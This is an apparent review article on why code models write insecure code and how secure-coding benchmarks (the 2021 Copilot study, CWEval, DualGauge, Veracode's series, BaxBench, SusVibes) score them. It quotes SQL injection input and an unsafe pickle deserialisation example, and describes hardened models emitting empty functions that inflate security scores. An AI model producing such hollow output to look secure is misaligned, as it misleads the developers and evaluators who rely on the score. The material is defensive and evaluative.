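# Security-hardened code generation and secure-coding benchmarks for code models

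## How code models come to write insecure code

A code model is a language model that writes or edits program code. Some autocomplete code in a text editor, while others run inside coding agents, which also read repositories, edit files and run commands over many steps. Their code often does what the developer asked but contains vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. Since 2021 researchers have built benchmarks that count these vulnerabilities, training and generation methods that aim to reduce them (hardening), and detectors that flag some of the rest before the code ships. All of this work responds to the tendency of code models to continue text in whatever way their training data makes likely.

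### One flaw in two lines

Take a web application that looks up a user by e-mail address. The program sends the database a command in SQL, the usual language for querying databases, and a visitor supplies part of that command through a form. A Python programmer can write this in two ways:

```python
# joined strings
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# parameterised
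cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

For an ordinary address, both lines fetch the same row. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the form, the version with joined strings sends the database `SELECT * FROM users WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`. The second condition is true of every row, so the query returns the whole table. This attack is called SQL injection. In the parameterised version, the database library receives the command and the value separately and treats the value only as data, so the same input matches no address.

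A functional test that looks up a real user gives the same result for the secure and insecure versions of the code, so code can pass all its tests and still be vulnerable to attack.

### Predicting the next token

A code model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, it computes a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's weights to minimise

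−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over a huge body of text and code. The sum shrinks when the model gives high probability to the token that really came next in the file. It contains no term for security, and a file with an injection flaw counts in the same way as a file without one.

In the example, the two versions are identical up to `email = `, where the flawed version continues with a quotation mark and the safe version with `%s`. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of comparable training files use the quotation mark. A model that fits its data well gives the quotation mark a probability of about 0.3, so if the software samples from the distribution, about 30% of completions are flawed. If the software always picks the most likely token instead, it produces the safe version for this prompt, but it produces the flawed version every time in contexts where the unsafe form is more common.

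Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that GitHub Copilot, an early commercial code assistant, produces the most likely completion of the preceding code, which need not be the best by any measure, including security. After pre-training, developers tune models on selected examples and human preferences, which changes how likely the model is to produce a given completion, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Generation and Training*, a review of 114 papers. How much tuning can change these probabilities is disputed. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) argues that once a model has learned insecure patterns in pre-training, later tuning has difficulty correcting them.

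### Where the insecure habits come from

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI predicted that Codex, the model family behind the first Copilot, would produce some insecure code because its training data included large amounts of untrusted code. The researchers then prompted Codex models of several sizes to call cryptographic libraries, and the models frequently produced clearly insecure configurations.

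Estimates of how much public code is insecure depend on who makes them and how. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran the analysis tool Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a public code dataset, using 686 rules, 582 of which concern security. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions for quality problems, and a fifth of those, about 1% of all functions, had a security problem. SQL injection was among the five most common security flaws. The share of functions with security flaws must be higher among those where such flaws could occur, because most functions never use a database or handle a password.

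The same researchers then tested whether flawed training code leads to flawed output. They fine-tuned (trained further) two versions of DeepSeek-Coder, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, one on the full dataset and the other on a copy without the flagged and the syntactically broken functions. Both versions then wrote the same 551,641 functions. The flagged share was 5.85% for the first version and 2.16% for the second, while their scores on a standard test of whether code works were nearly equal, at 51% and 50%. The paper's totals imply that security problems fell less than the overall flagged share, from roughly 5,000 to 2,800, or about 45%.

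Using Semgrep both to clean the training data and to grade the output weakens the experiment, because flaws that Semgrep cannot detect may have survived. The experiment also covers only one small model and only the fine-tuning stage. Still, it changed the training data directly, while most work can only observe finished models. The security problems that remained after the cleaning presumably came from pre-training, which the researchers could not alter.

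Old training code makes the problem worse because security standards change. Programmers once considered it secure to store passwords using MD5, a function that converts each password into a fixed-length string. Later, the standard was a single round of the stronger SHA-256 with some random data added, and best practice is now a deliberately slow method such as bcrypt. Pearce and colleagues suggest that Copilot kept proposing MD5 because old, unmaintained code still uses it. Training data may also contain the vulnerable version of a file even though a fixed version is public. An audit cited by He and colleagues found 19,944 such files in a training corpus.

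Tutorials and forum answers probably contribute too. They favour short code that illustrates one idea, and input checks distract from it. DeepSeek-Coder's pre-training data included text from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that found vulnerable snippets on Stack Overflow, the network's best-known site. But the experiment by Improta and colleagues used only repository code, and how much tutorials add is unknown.

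### Naming and finding flaws

Researchers classify flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE that gives each type of mistake a number. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which a program builds a database command from outside input without neutralising characters that could change the command's meaning. The catalogue is a tree that runs from broad types to specific ones, so a single mistake can have several numbers. Pearce and colleagues describe a shopping-list program in C that asks how many items the user wants and reserves that much memory without checking the answer. This mistake is CWE-20 (improper input validation), but also the narrower CWE-1284 and the still narrower CWE-789. Counts of "the same flaw" therefore depend on which level of the tree is used.

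A static analyser looks for flaws without running the program. CodeQL, GitHub's tool, builds a graph of the program's structure and data and runs queries over it. For CWE-89 (SQL injection), the query looks for a path that lets outside input reach a database command without protection. Semgrep matches patterns in the source text and does not need code that compiles, so it is practical for checking millions of fragments. Both tools can raise false alarms and miss flaws. CodeQL, for instance, is weak at working out the sizes of memory buffers, which matters a great deal in C.

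An exploit test runs the program and attacks it. For the example above, the tester would start the application with a dummy database, submit `' OR '1'='1` and check whether other users' rows come back. Getting those rows confirms the flaw, but a failed attack shows little. Livshits (2026) points out in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that large programs have far too many possible paths to try, so a failed attack often means only that the test never reached the vulnerable path.

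Either method can produce a flaw rate, the share of generated programs that contain a flaw. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

### The 2021 study of GitHub Copilot

Pearce and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this problem in August 2021, when Copilot was still a technical preview. They prepared 89 scenarios, short unfinished programs that were free of a particular CWE but in which a naive, working completion could introduce it. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each scenario and discarded duplicates and code that would not compile. They checked the remaining completions with CodeQL where possible and by hand otherwise.

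| Part of the study | Scenarios | Valid programs | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 CWEs from MITRE's "Top 25" list, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| SQL injection in Python, with varied prompts | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Hardware flaws, in the chip-design language Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |
| Total | 89 | 1,689 | about 40% |

In the first part, half of the C programs were flawed, compared with 38% of the Python programs. Copilot ranked its completions by a confidence score, but this gave users little protection because the top-ranked completion was flawed in 39% of all scenarios.

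The 40% covers only situations the researchers chose because they invite a flaw. Most code is not like that, but people often quote the figure as if it described everything Copilot wrote. In other respects the researchers counted leniently. They checked each program only for the CWE its scenario targeted, although many had other flaws, and they marked a completion safe if it built an unsafe query but broke off before sending it. They did not check whether the programs did what the prompt asked, or whether an attacker could have exploited the flaws.

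In the middle part of the study, the base prompt asked Copilot for a function that removes an e-mail address from a list of subscriptions. The top completion used a parameterised query, and 6 of the 25 completions were flawed. The count was 10 of 25 when the comment was reworded, 13 of 23 when it contained spelling mistakes, and 12 of 25 when a comment said that someone had fixed an SQL injection vulnerability. With so few samples, these differences could be partly noise, and the researchers warn against firm statistical conclusions. Other code in the file had an effect far too large to be noise. When the file already contained another function with a safe query, none of 18 completions was flawed, but when that function's query was unsafe, 17 of 18 were. Next-token prediction would lead one to expect this, because a file with one query built by joining strings is likely to contain more.

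Later work suggests that good examples do not always help this much. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, used 200 vulnerable functions covering 75 CWE types. Models given the patched version of a function reproduced the vulnerability at least as often as models given the vulnerable version. SQL injection may be an easy case because its safe form is short and a model can copy it from one function to the next.

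The 2021 Copilot's flaw rate is out of date, and later sections give current figures. In 2023, Majdinasab and colleagues repeated the Python scenarios with a newer version and found that the share of flawed completions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, though the comparison is rough because they removed duplicates by a stricter method. In a web handler that unsubscribes an e-mail address, SQL injection fell from 8 of 12 completions to none of 16. But in some other scenarios, flawed completions became the majority. SQL injection rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27 in a function that saves a message to a database, and unsafe data loading (CWE-502) rose from 5 of 19 to 17 of 22 in a web endpoint that reads YAML.

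The problem is not limited to Copilot. In *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*, Basic and Giaretta (2026) reviewed 21 studies of generated code and found injection flaws in 17 of them, including SQL injection (CWE-89) in nine. They did not compare flaw rates across the studies, because the tasks and test set-ups differ too much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs from nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same coding errors. The paper attributes the shared errors to similar training data, which is plausible, but the count alone cannot establish it.

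If many developers get their code from a few models, a lower average number of flaws may not mean fewer shared flaws. The same mistake could appear in the same place in thousands of systems, so an attacker who finds it in one would know where to look in the others. Do hardening and detection reduce that shared risk, or only the average number of flaws?

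## What counts as an insecure suggestion and how it is scored

An insecure suggestion is model-proposed code that contains a security flaw according to a stated test. The definition must include the test because the same code often passes one test and fails another. Whether hardening reduces shared flaws or only the average number of flaws therefore depends partly on which programs researchers count as flawed.

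### From suggestion to attack

An insecure suggestion does no harm by itself. If a model proposes an SQL query built by joining strings, the developer may reject or rewrite it, or a reviewer or scanner may catch it before release. If it ships, an attacker still has to be able to reach the flaw. Anyone can exploit it if the query includes an e-mail address entered in a public web form, but outsiders cannot if the address comes from a fixed list inside an internal script.

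Two user studies from 2022 looked at how people turn suggestions into finished code, using versions of Codex that are now long out of date. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks such as encrypting a string or adding a row to a database. The 33 people with an AI assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than the other 14 on four of the five tasks, and they were more likely to believe their code was secure.

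*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found little difference in security between students who programmed with a model's suggestions and those who programmed without them. The 58 students had two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Those who received suggestions produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs came from code the students had written themselves and 36% from suggestions they had accepted, so measuring only the model's flaw rate would have missed most of the bugs in these programs.

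Perry and colleagues point out that the C study used a weaker model and only one language, and that their own results for C were also mixed. Both studies are small, and neither followed code into a released product. Perry and colleagues also cite older evidence that copied flaws do ship, from a study that found Stack Overflow snippets in 15.4% of Android apps, with vulnerabilities in 97.9% of those cases. Most research on code models nevertheless measures suggestions, because researchers can generate and test thousands of them without involving developers.

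### Static analysers

A static analyser finds only the flaws that its rules describe, so a small change in how code is written can hide a flaw from it. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web page that should redirect visitors only to addresses at `example.com`. CodeQL flags an insecure version that checks whether `.example.com` occurs anywhere in the host name, which lets through `a.example.com.attack.com`. A version that stores `example.com` in a variable before making the same kind of check is just as insecure, but CodeQL misses it because its rule looks for literal text inside the comparison.

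Incomplete code can also change an analyser's results. The benchmark CyberSecEval includes 1,916 code samples that its own analyser had marked as vulnerable. When Peng and colleagues ran the analyser again on the samples as published, it flagged only 562, because many were fragments with syntax errors or missing dependencies.

Analysers also disagree with each other. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) ran three of them on the same Python programs, which a hardened version of Qwen2.5-Coder had written for 1,140 tasks. CodeQL passed 98.8% of the programs, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. The most common finding was a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327), which Bearer reported 200 times. Part of the gap may therefore come from different policies, since one tool may flag every use of an old hash function while another flags it only where it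 is used for security.

### Exploit tests

An exploit test depends less on how the code is written because it checks what the program does. For the redirect task, Peng and colleagues call the function with `https://attack-example.com` and require it to return the safe address instead. Their other tests set a time limit to catch programs that an attacker could stall, check whether a database is intact after an attempted SQL injection, or run C programs with a tool that reports illegal memory access. They also write one secure and one insecure solution for each task to confirm that the tests distinguish them.

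An exploit test can miss flaws that its attacks never reach, and it can also miss a flaw that it triggers. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that should refuse to open files outside a permitted folder. Given a forbidden path, both return nothing and exit normally, so a test that compares only outputs would pass both. However, the secure program rejects the path without trying to open the file, while the vulnerable one tries to open it and fails only because it can't find the file.

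False alarms usually come from the test's assumptions. For example, a redirect function that stops with an error when it receives a hostile address has blocked the attack, but it fails a test that expects a particular address back. Patir and colleagues avoid this by specifying an attack and a forbidden result for each test, and accepting any defence that prevents that result. They use a language model to judge whether the result occurred.

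### Language-model judges

The simplest way to use a language model as a judge is to show it a program and ask whether the code is vulnerable. Dai and colleagues tried this with two models from 2024 and checked the verdicts by hand, along with those of the three static analysers. They describe a sample of 44 programs, but their results add up to 42, half of them vulnerable:

| Judge | Vulnerable programs found (of 21) | Secure programs wrongly flagged (of 21) |
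|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

Llama flagged every program, vulnerable or not, so its verdicts carried no information. Qwen did barely better, and once reported that a program leaked sensitive data through its logs when the program kept no logs. CodeQL raised no false alarms but missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. The sample is small and comes from a single hardened model, so these rates may not hold elsewhere.

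Language models do much better with a narrower question. Patir and colleagues gave their judge the code, the attack, a record of what the program did and the result the attack must not achieve. They compared three models with human labels on 307 test results, about half from security tests and the rest from functional tests. GPT-5 nano, the cheapest model, passed about 88% of the results that humans had passed, and the human labels agreed with about 91% of its passes. It erred slightly more often by flagging secure behaviour than by passing insecure behaviour. The larger models were about as accurate overall. Agreement was weakest for SQL and code injection, but with only five or six cases of each, that could be chance.

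Even with a good prompt, a model judge can be unreliable. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) warns that small changes in wording can change a model's answer, and that a provider may update a model without changing its name, so the same judge may grade differently a few months later. Long functions are also a problem, especially for smaller models. About 49% of the vulnerable functions examined in the paper were longer than 512 tokens, a common input limit for such models, and a judge cannot find a flaw in code that has been cut off.

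### Human review

Researchers usually treat human verdicts as the truth when they evaluate other ways of judging code, but people also disagree. In the study by Perry and colleagues, two raters assessed the security of every solution. Their agreement ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest for signing a message with a cryptographic key. When the raters disagreed, three of the researchers met and decided by majority. Reviewing code this way takes too long for a benchmark with thousands of programs.

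Experts also make mistakes. Peng and colleagues present one redirect check as secure code that CodeQL wrongly flags, but CodeQL was right. The check splits the host name at the dots, rejoins the last two parts and tests whether the result ends in `example.com`. For `attack-example.com`, the result is the whole host name, which does end in `example.com`, so the check lets the attacker's site through.

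In other cases, the right verdict depends on facts outside the code. Dai and colleagues say CodeQL missed a vulnerability when it passed a program that runs a shell script without checking it for malicious commands (CWE-78, command injection). But the task was to run the backup script that the caller provides. The program does what it should if only an administrator can choose the script, but the flaw is severe if a visitor to a website can choose it.

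### Why three judges disagreed about one function

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation*, give a short example of such a disagreement. A model hardened with SVEN, a training method from 2023, wrote a function that reads a login token from the headers of a request. In simplified form:

```python
def check_token(headers):
    data = base64.b64decode(headers["AuthToken"])
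    try:
        return pickle.loads(data)
    except pickle.UnpicklingError:
        raise AuthFail("bad token")
```

Pickle is a Python format for storing data. A pickle can contain instructions to call functions, and `pickle.loads` runs them while it rebuilds the data, so anyone who can choose the token can run commands on the server. This vulnerability is CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data. Bandit and GPT-4o both flagged the function, but CodeQL reported nothing.

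Bandit looks for dangerous calls and flags `pickle.loads` regardless of where the data comes from, even if a program only reloads a file it saved itself. GPT-4o could infer a web request from names such as `headers` and `AuthToken`. CodeQL reports a flaw only if it can trace a path from outside input to the dangerous call.

Tessa and colleagues say that CodeQL lost track of the data at the `try` block, but they report no test of this. A simpler explanation may be that CodeQL had no outside input to trace, because `headers` is an ordinary parameter in this function and nothing shows that it comes from a web request. Removing the `try` block and running CodeQL again would show which explanation is right.

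The paper criticises static analysers for matching patterns in code without accounting for what the code does. Bandit largely works this way, yet it caught this flaw. CodeQL missed it because it requires more evidence than a pattern match. An exploit test could send a token that creates a harmless file and check whether the file appears, but this test would also rely on the assumption that outsiders control the header.

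### Turning verdicts into scores

Researchers combine the verdicts on individual programs into a score. The most common scores come from *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) or from earlier work it builds on. Suppose a model writes n programs for one prompt, of which c pass the functional tests and b both pass and are secure. After researchers remove duplicates and programs that do not compile, m programs remain, of which s are secure. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n.

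```
security rate  =  s / m
pass@k         =  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
secure-pass@k  =  1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)
secure@k_pass  =  1 − C(c − b, k) / C(c, k)
```

The fraction in the pass@k formula is the probability that k programs drawn at random are all broken, so subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one works. Secure-pass@k is calculated the same way and gives the probability that at least one of the k programs is both working and secure. Secure@k_pass draws k programs from only the working ones and gives the probability that at least one is secure. Fu and colleagues set secure@k_pass to 0 if no program works. For a whole benchmark, researchers average these three scores over all prompts.

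Take an invented set of ten different programs, all of which compile:

| | Secure | Insecure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Does not work | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The security rate is 7/10 (70%). For k = 1, the other formulas also reduce to simple shares: pass@1 is 6/10 (60%), secure-pass@1 is 4/10 (40%), and secure@1_pass is 4/6 (67%).

For k = 2, there are C(10, 2) = 45 pairs. Six of them contain only broken programs, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 87%. Fifteen pairs contain no program that is both working and secure, so secure-pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 67%. The six working programs form 15 pairs, and one of those contains only insecure programs, so secure@2_pass is 1 − 1/15, or 93%.

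That 93% looks reassuring even though a third of the working programs are insecure. A developer with two suggestions can run tests to find one that works, but usually has no test to identify the secure one. For security, k = 1 is therefore closer to what a developer experiences.

A joint score for function and security is needed because separate scores don't show how many programs are both working and secure. If 6 of 10 programs work and 7 are secure, anywhere from 3 to 6 could be both. The uncertainty is greater when the two scores come from different benchmarks, as they did in much early work on hardening. Fu and colleagues found that one hardened model had a security rate of 71.9% but a joint score (secure-pass@1) of 29.1%.

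Peng and colleagues use secure-pass@k under the name func-sec@k. Dai and colleagues consider this metric too strict, because a program that fails one functional test may need only a small repair. In their metric, SAFE@k, an insecure program scores 0, and a secure program that passes a share p of its functional tests scores (eᵖ − 1)/(e − 1). For example, a secure program that passes half of its tests gets 0.38.

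Scores also depend on how many security tests a program must pass to count as secure. In the Python tests by Patir and colleagues, GPT-5 passed 72.7% of the individual security tests, but it passed every security test on only 34.5% of the tasks. A report could present either figure as the share of secure results.

### Why an empty function counts as secure

The easiest way to write code without flaws is to write no code:

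```python
def find_user(email):
    pass
```

This function is useless but secure, and every judge should call it secure. A static analyser finds no dangerous call in it, and an SQL injection attack returns no rows because the function never contacts the database.

Hardened models do produce such code. Fu and colleagues asked a model hardened with SVEN for a web handler that checks whether an address responds, and it wrote only comments. Dai and colleagues show a program that worked but had a flaw in how it handled file paths. After they applied CodeGuard+, which steers the model while it writes, only the imports and the function header remained.

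Suppose a hardening method replaces the three insecure programs in the invented set with empty functions and leaves the other seven unchanged:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 70% | 100% |
| pass@1 | 60% | 40% |
| secure-pass@1 | 40% | 40% |
| secure@1_pass | 67% | 100% |

Two of the scores have risen to 100%, although the model has written no more secure, working programs than before. Secure@1_pass rises because it counts only working programs, and the insecure ones no longer work. Only secure-pass@1 shows that the developer has gained no usable secure code. Having two fewer programs that work but are insecure may be worth something to the developer, but it lowers pass@1.

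### Why an average cannot show a recurring flaw

All of these scores treat each program as a separate success or failure. Suppose two models each write ten programs for each of ten tasks, and all the programs work. The first model writes three insecure programs for every task, while the second writes ten insecure programs for three of the tasks and none for the other seven. Both models have 30 insecure programs out of 100, so both have a secure-pass@1 of 70%, although every developer who gives the second model one of those three tasks gets an insecure program.

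Increasing k reveals part of this difference. Secure-pass@2 is 93% for the first model but still 70% for the second, for which a second attempt never helps. But no value of k can show whether the 30 insecure programs contain the same mistake, because the formulas use only the number of insecure programs. The scores would be the same whether the programs had 30 unrelated flaws, each of which an attacker would have to find separately, or all accepted the same forged login token, so that one discovery would let an attacker into all 30.

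Researchers remove duplicate programs before they calculate the security rate, so the rate can hide how often a model repeats a flaw. Fu and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure program once. Removing the duplicates leaves one of each, for a security rate of 50%, although nine out of ten developers would have received the vulnerable program.

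To find recurring flaws, researchers have to record which flaw each program contains and where, keep duplicates, and compare programs written for different prompts and applications. A CWE number alone is too coarse for this. Two programs can both have CWE-89 (SQL injection) in different parts of the code and need different attacks, while one attack would work on two copies of the same flawed login check.

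## The benchmarks and what current models score

Benchmarks for secure code differ most in how much the model has to produce. In some it writes a single function, in others it writes a complete web back end or changes a large existing project, and in one it only chooses between two versions of a function. In autumn 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% on a test of single functions and 20% on a test of changes to real projects. Since both scores are for the same model, most of the gap must come from how the tests work.

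### Single functions

Meta built CyberSecEval, released in 2023, by running its static analyser, the Insecure Code Detector, over open-source repositories and collecting the passages it marked as vulnerable. The model receives the code before each passage and writes a continuation, which the same analyser checks. The original benchmark did not test whether the code worked. It is still useful for comparing generations of models because researchers ran it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023.

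Later benchmarks run the code. For each task in CWEval, such as the redirect function described earlier, Peng and colleagues wrote functional tests and attacks, so every program is tested for both correctness and security. According to Patir and colleagues, SecCodePLT, a benchmark from 2024, has only partial versions of both kinds of test. In *TOSSS*, Damie, Makhanu and colleagues (2026) compare the methods of 15 benchmarks and list SecCodeBench as a set of hand-built tasks judged by a language model. SecCodeBench now has a second version, SecCodeBench-V2.

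For their benchmark DualGauge, Patir and colleagues rewrote 307 tasks from CyberSecEval and two other collections as plain-language descriptions, with no starting code, function name or hint of how to write the program. The tasks cover 90 CWEs. Three language models generated draft tests, which people checked, merged and extended. Another language model works out how to start each finished program and installs the libraries it needs, without changing the program's code.

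Of the ten models that wrote code without an agent, GPT-5 did best. In Python, 38.6% of its programs passed every functional test, and 14.8% also passed every security test (the joint score). About 38% of its working programs were therefore secure, only slightly more than the 34.5% of all its programs. Its joint score in C++ and JavaScript was about 8%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a joint score of 24.3% in Python with the newer GPT-5.4. OpenHands, an open-source agent, scored 9.5% with the same model, and over half of its actions were routine tasks such as listing the files in an empty folder.

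The researchers also examined 60 failures by hand. In 14 of 15 functional failures, the program computed the right result but returned it in the wrong form, for instance inside a JSON structure that the tests did not expect. The low functional scores therefore reflect vague prompts more than an inability to program. Among the security failures, nine of ten programs that failed to control their input did contain a check, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, but the attack got past it.

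### Veracode's series

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has tested models on single functions every few months since July 2025. It uses 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaw types. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do but does not mention security. Veracode's own static analyser checks the result.

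The flaw types include SQL injection (CWE-89), weak cryptography (CWE-327), cross-site scripting (CWE-80) and log injection (CWE-117). In cross-site scripting, a web page displays a visitor's input without neutralising it, so the input can run as a script in someone else's browser. In log injection, an attacker adds false entries to the program's log by putting line breaks into the input.

| Release | Average secure | Best model | SQL injection | Cryptography | Cross-site scripting | Log injection |
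|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 55% | – | – | – | 14% | 12% |
| October 2025 | – | GPT-5 Mini, 72% | – | – | under 14% | about 12% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | – | 82% | 86% | 15% | 13% |
| July 2026 | 56% | GPT-5.5, 68% | 83% | 87% | 15% | 12% |
| October 2026 | 62% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, 73% | 84% | 87% | 18% | 13% |

In Veracode's tests, the average share of secure programs hardly changed for a year. It was 55% in the first report and still 55% in the *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported 56% in July, and eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (2026) gave a breakdown by flaw type that was almost the same as in spring. In October, Veracode (2026) reported 62% for 18 models, with scores from 44% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 73% for the two highest-scoring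 models.

The best score has risen by one point in a year, from the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini to 73%. That is a difference of less than one task in 80. Veracode presents 73% as a new high and compares it with the 68% that GPT-5.5 reached in July, but GPT-5 had also scored higher than that in the 2025 report, at 70%. The bigger change is that more models now score close to the best. Six of the 11 models in July scored between 50% and 53%, while ten of the 18 in October scored above 60%. The average covers a different set of models each time, though, and Qwen 3.7-Max, which was in both sets, scored 50% both times.

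According to Veracode, most of the October gain came from cross-site scripting, while log injection stalled. Each flaw type has 20 tasks, so the overall score should equal the average of the four types, but for October that average is 50.5% and the reported overall score is 62%. The breakdown by flaw type probably covers every model Veracode has tested since it began, over 150 by spring 2026, not just the latest 18.

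A rough calculation supports this reading. If 18 of 150 models are new, they must have averaged about 40% on cross-site scripting to lift the whole group from 15% to 18%, and about 20% on log injection to lift it from 12% to 13%. The same calculation gives about 90% each for SQL injection and cryptography. The four estimates average about 60%, close to the published 62%. Rounding makes each estimate uncertain by up to eight points. Even so, new models seem to have improved much more on cross-site scripting than the group average did, and they still fail most log injection tasks.

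It is unclear why models improved at avoiding cross-site scripting but not log injection. Veracode now says that models can learn to avoid cross-site scripting by recognising patterns, whereas avoiding log injection requires following data through several functions. In the spring, it had said that cross-site scripting also required following data through a program and was out of reach for current models. It offers no experiment to support either explanation. Results also differed by language: in October, 64% of Python programs were secure, compared with only 31% of Java programs. Veracode suspects this is because models learned from old Java code.

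The series also has only four flaw types, so a model could get much better at checking who may open a file, for example, without any change in its score. Veracode reports whether the code has valid syntax, which nearly all of it does, but that is much weaker than a functional test. Veracode also sells the scanner used to score the code. In the October release, it recommends using its scanning with a model that scores 60% over using a model that scores 73% without scanning, but it gives no measurements of the combination.

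### Whole back ends

*BaxBench* (2025) tests models on writing back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, answer requests and store data. Its 392 tasks combine 28 application descriptions with 14 programming frameworks. The model writes the complete program and the testers run it. For a service that stores private notes, for example, functional tests would create an account, save a note and read it back. An exploit test might then log in as a second user and request the first user's note.

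Each attack goes through the running application, so a successful one shows that an outsider can reach the flaw, which testing an isolated function cannot show. However, someone has to write each attack by hand.

The best model in the *BaxBench* paper was OpenAI's o1, which wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could exploit about half of each model's correct programs. Models did worse in less popular frameworks, both in getting the application to work and in keeping it secure. These results are from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all those tested.

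### Changes to real projects

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from mistakes that human programmers made in open-source projects. Each task starts from a published security fix. The researchers remove the affected feature from the project and describe in plain language what it should do. A coding agent then has to write the feature again. It can see the rest of the project and the functional tests, but not the security tests, which come from the original fix.

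*Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) counts 200 tasks in the benchmark, drawn from 108 Python projects and covering 77 CWEs. On another version with 186 tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that SWE-Agent, a research agent, wrote working code 57% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4, but code that both worked and was secure only 11.8% of the time. Adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem.

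SusVibes is hard because it uses only tasks for which a human programmer had written a vulnerable version. The original developers would have scored zero, so an agent's low score does not show that it writes worse code than people do. The security tests for each task check for only one historical flaw, so a program that passes them may contain other flaws.

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for software developers, runs SusVibes on commercial agents and publishes the results as the Agent Security League. Each agent gets one attempt per task. It is told to follow good security practice, but not that the task involves an old vulnerability.

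Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, describes a task from Vyper, a programming language for blockchain applications, whose compiler had a flaw in how it copied arrays (CVE-2023-31146). A program uses an array's stored length to block reads past the array's end. The flawed compiler stored the new length before it copied the data, so if the new array was built from the old one, the program could read past the old end. The fix copies the data before storing the length. If someone swaps those steps back, every functional test in the project still passes.

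Claude Fable 5.1 solved this task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In September 2026 it led the League, with 87.2% of its patches working and 37.4% both working and secure. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives the secure score as 36.9%, which is one task fewer out of the 179 that seem to count. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, produced working patches for 82.1% of tasks and patches that were both working and secure for 34.1%. Each model attempted each task once, so chance could easily explain the three-point gap in their secure scores.

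The best secure score roughly doubled between April and September, while the best functional score barely changed. In April, the best secure score was 17.3%, for GPT-5.4 in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor had a functional score of 84.4% but a secure score of only 7.8%. Compagna concluded at the time that agents were getting better at writing code that works but not code that is safe.

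Part of that rise may come from changes in scoring. In June, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) scored the same GPT-5.4 run at 21.8%, up from 17.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 23.5% in July, as reported in Compagna's *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), to 20.1% in the September comparison. Differences of three or four points between League scores from different months therefore mean little.

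Haynes also calculates the share of working patches that were secure, which was 43% for Fable 5.1 (67 of 156) and 42% for Astra. Because the two figures are so close, he infers that the difficulty lies in the problem and not in one company's model. That may be right, but two agents with the same rate can fail on different tasks. The older Claude Opus 5 had 44%, so Fable 5.1 ranks above it because more of its patches work, not because its working patches are more often secure.

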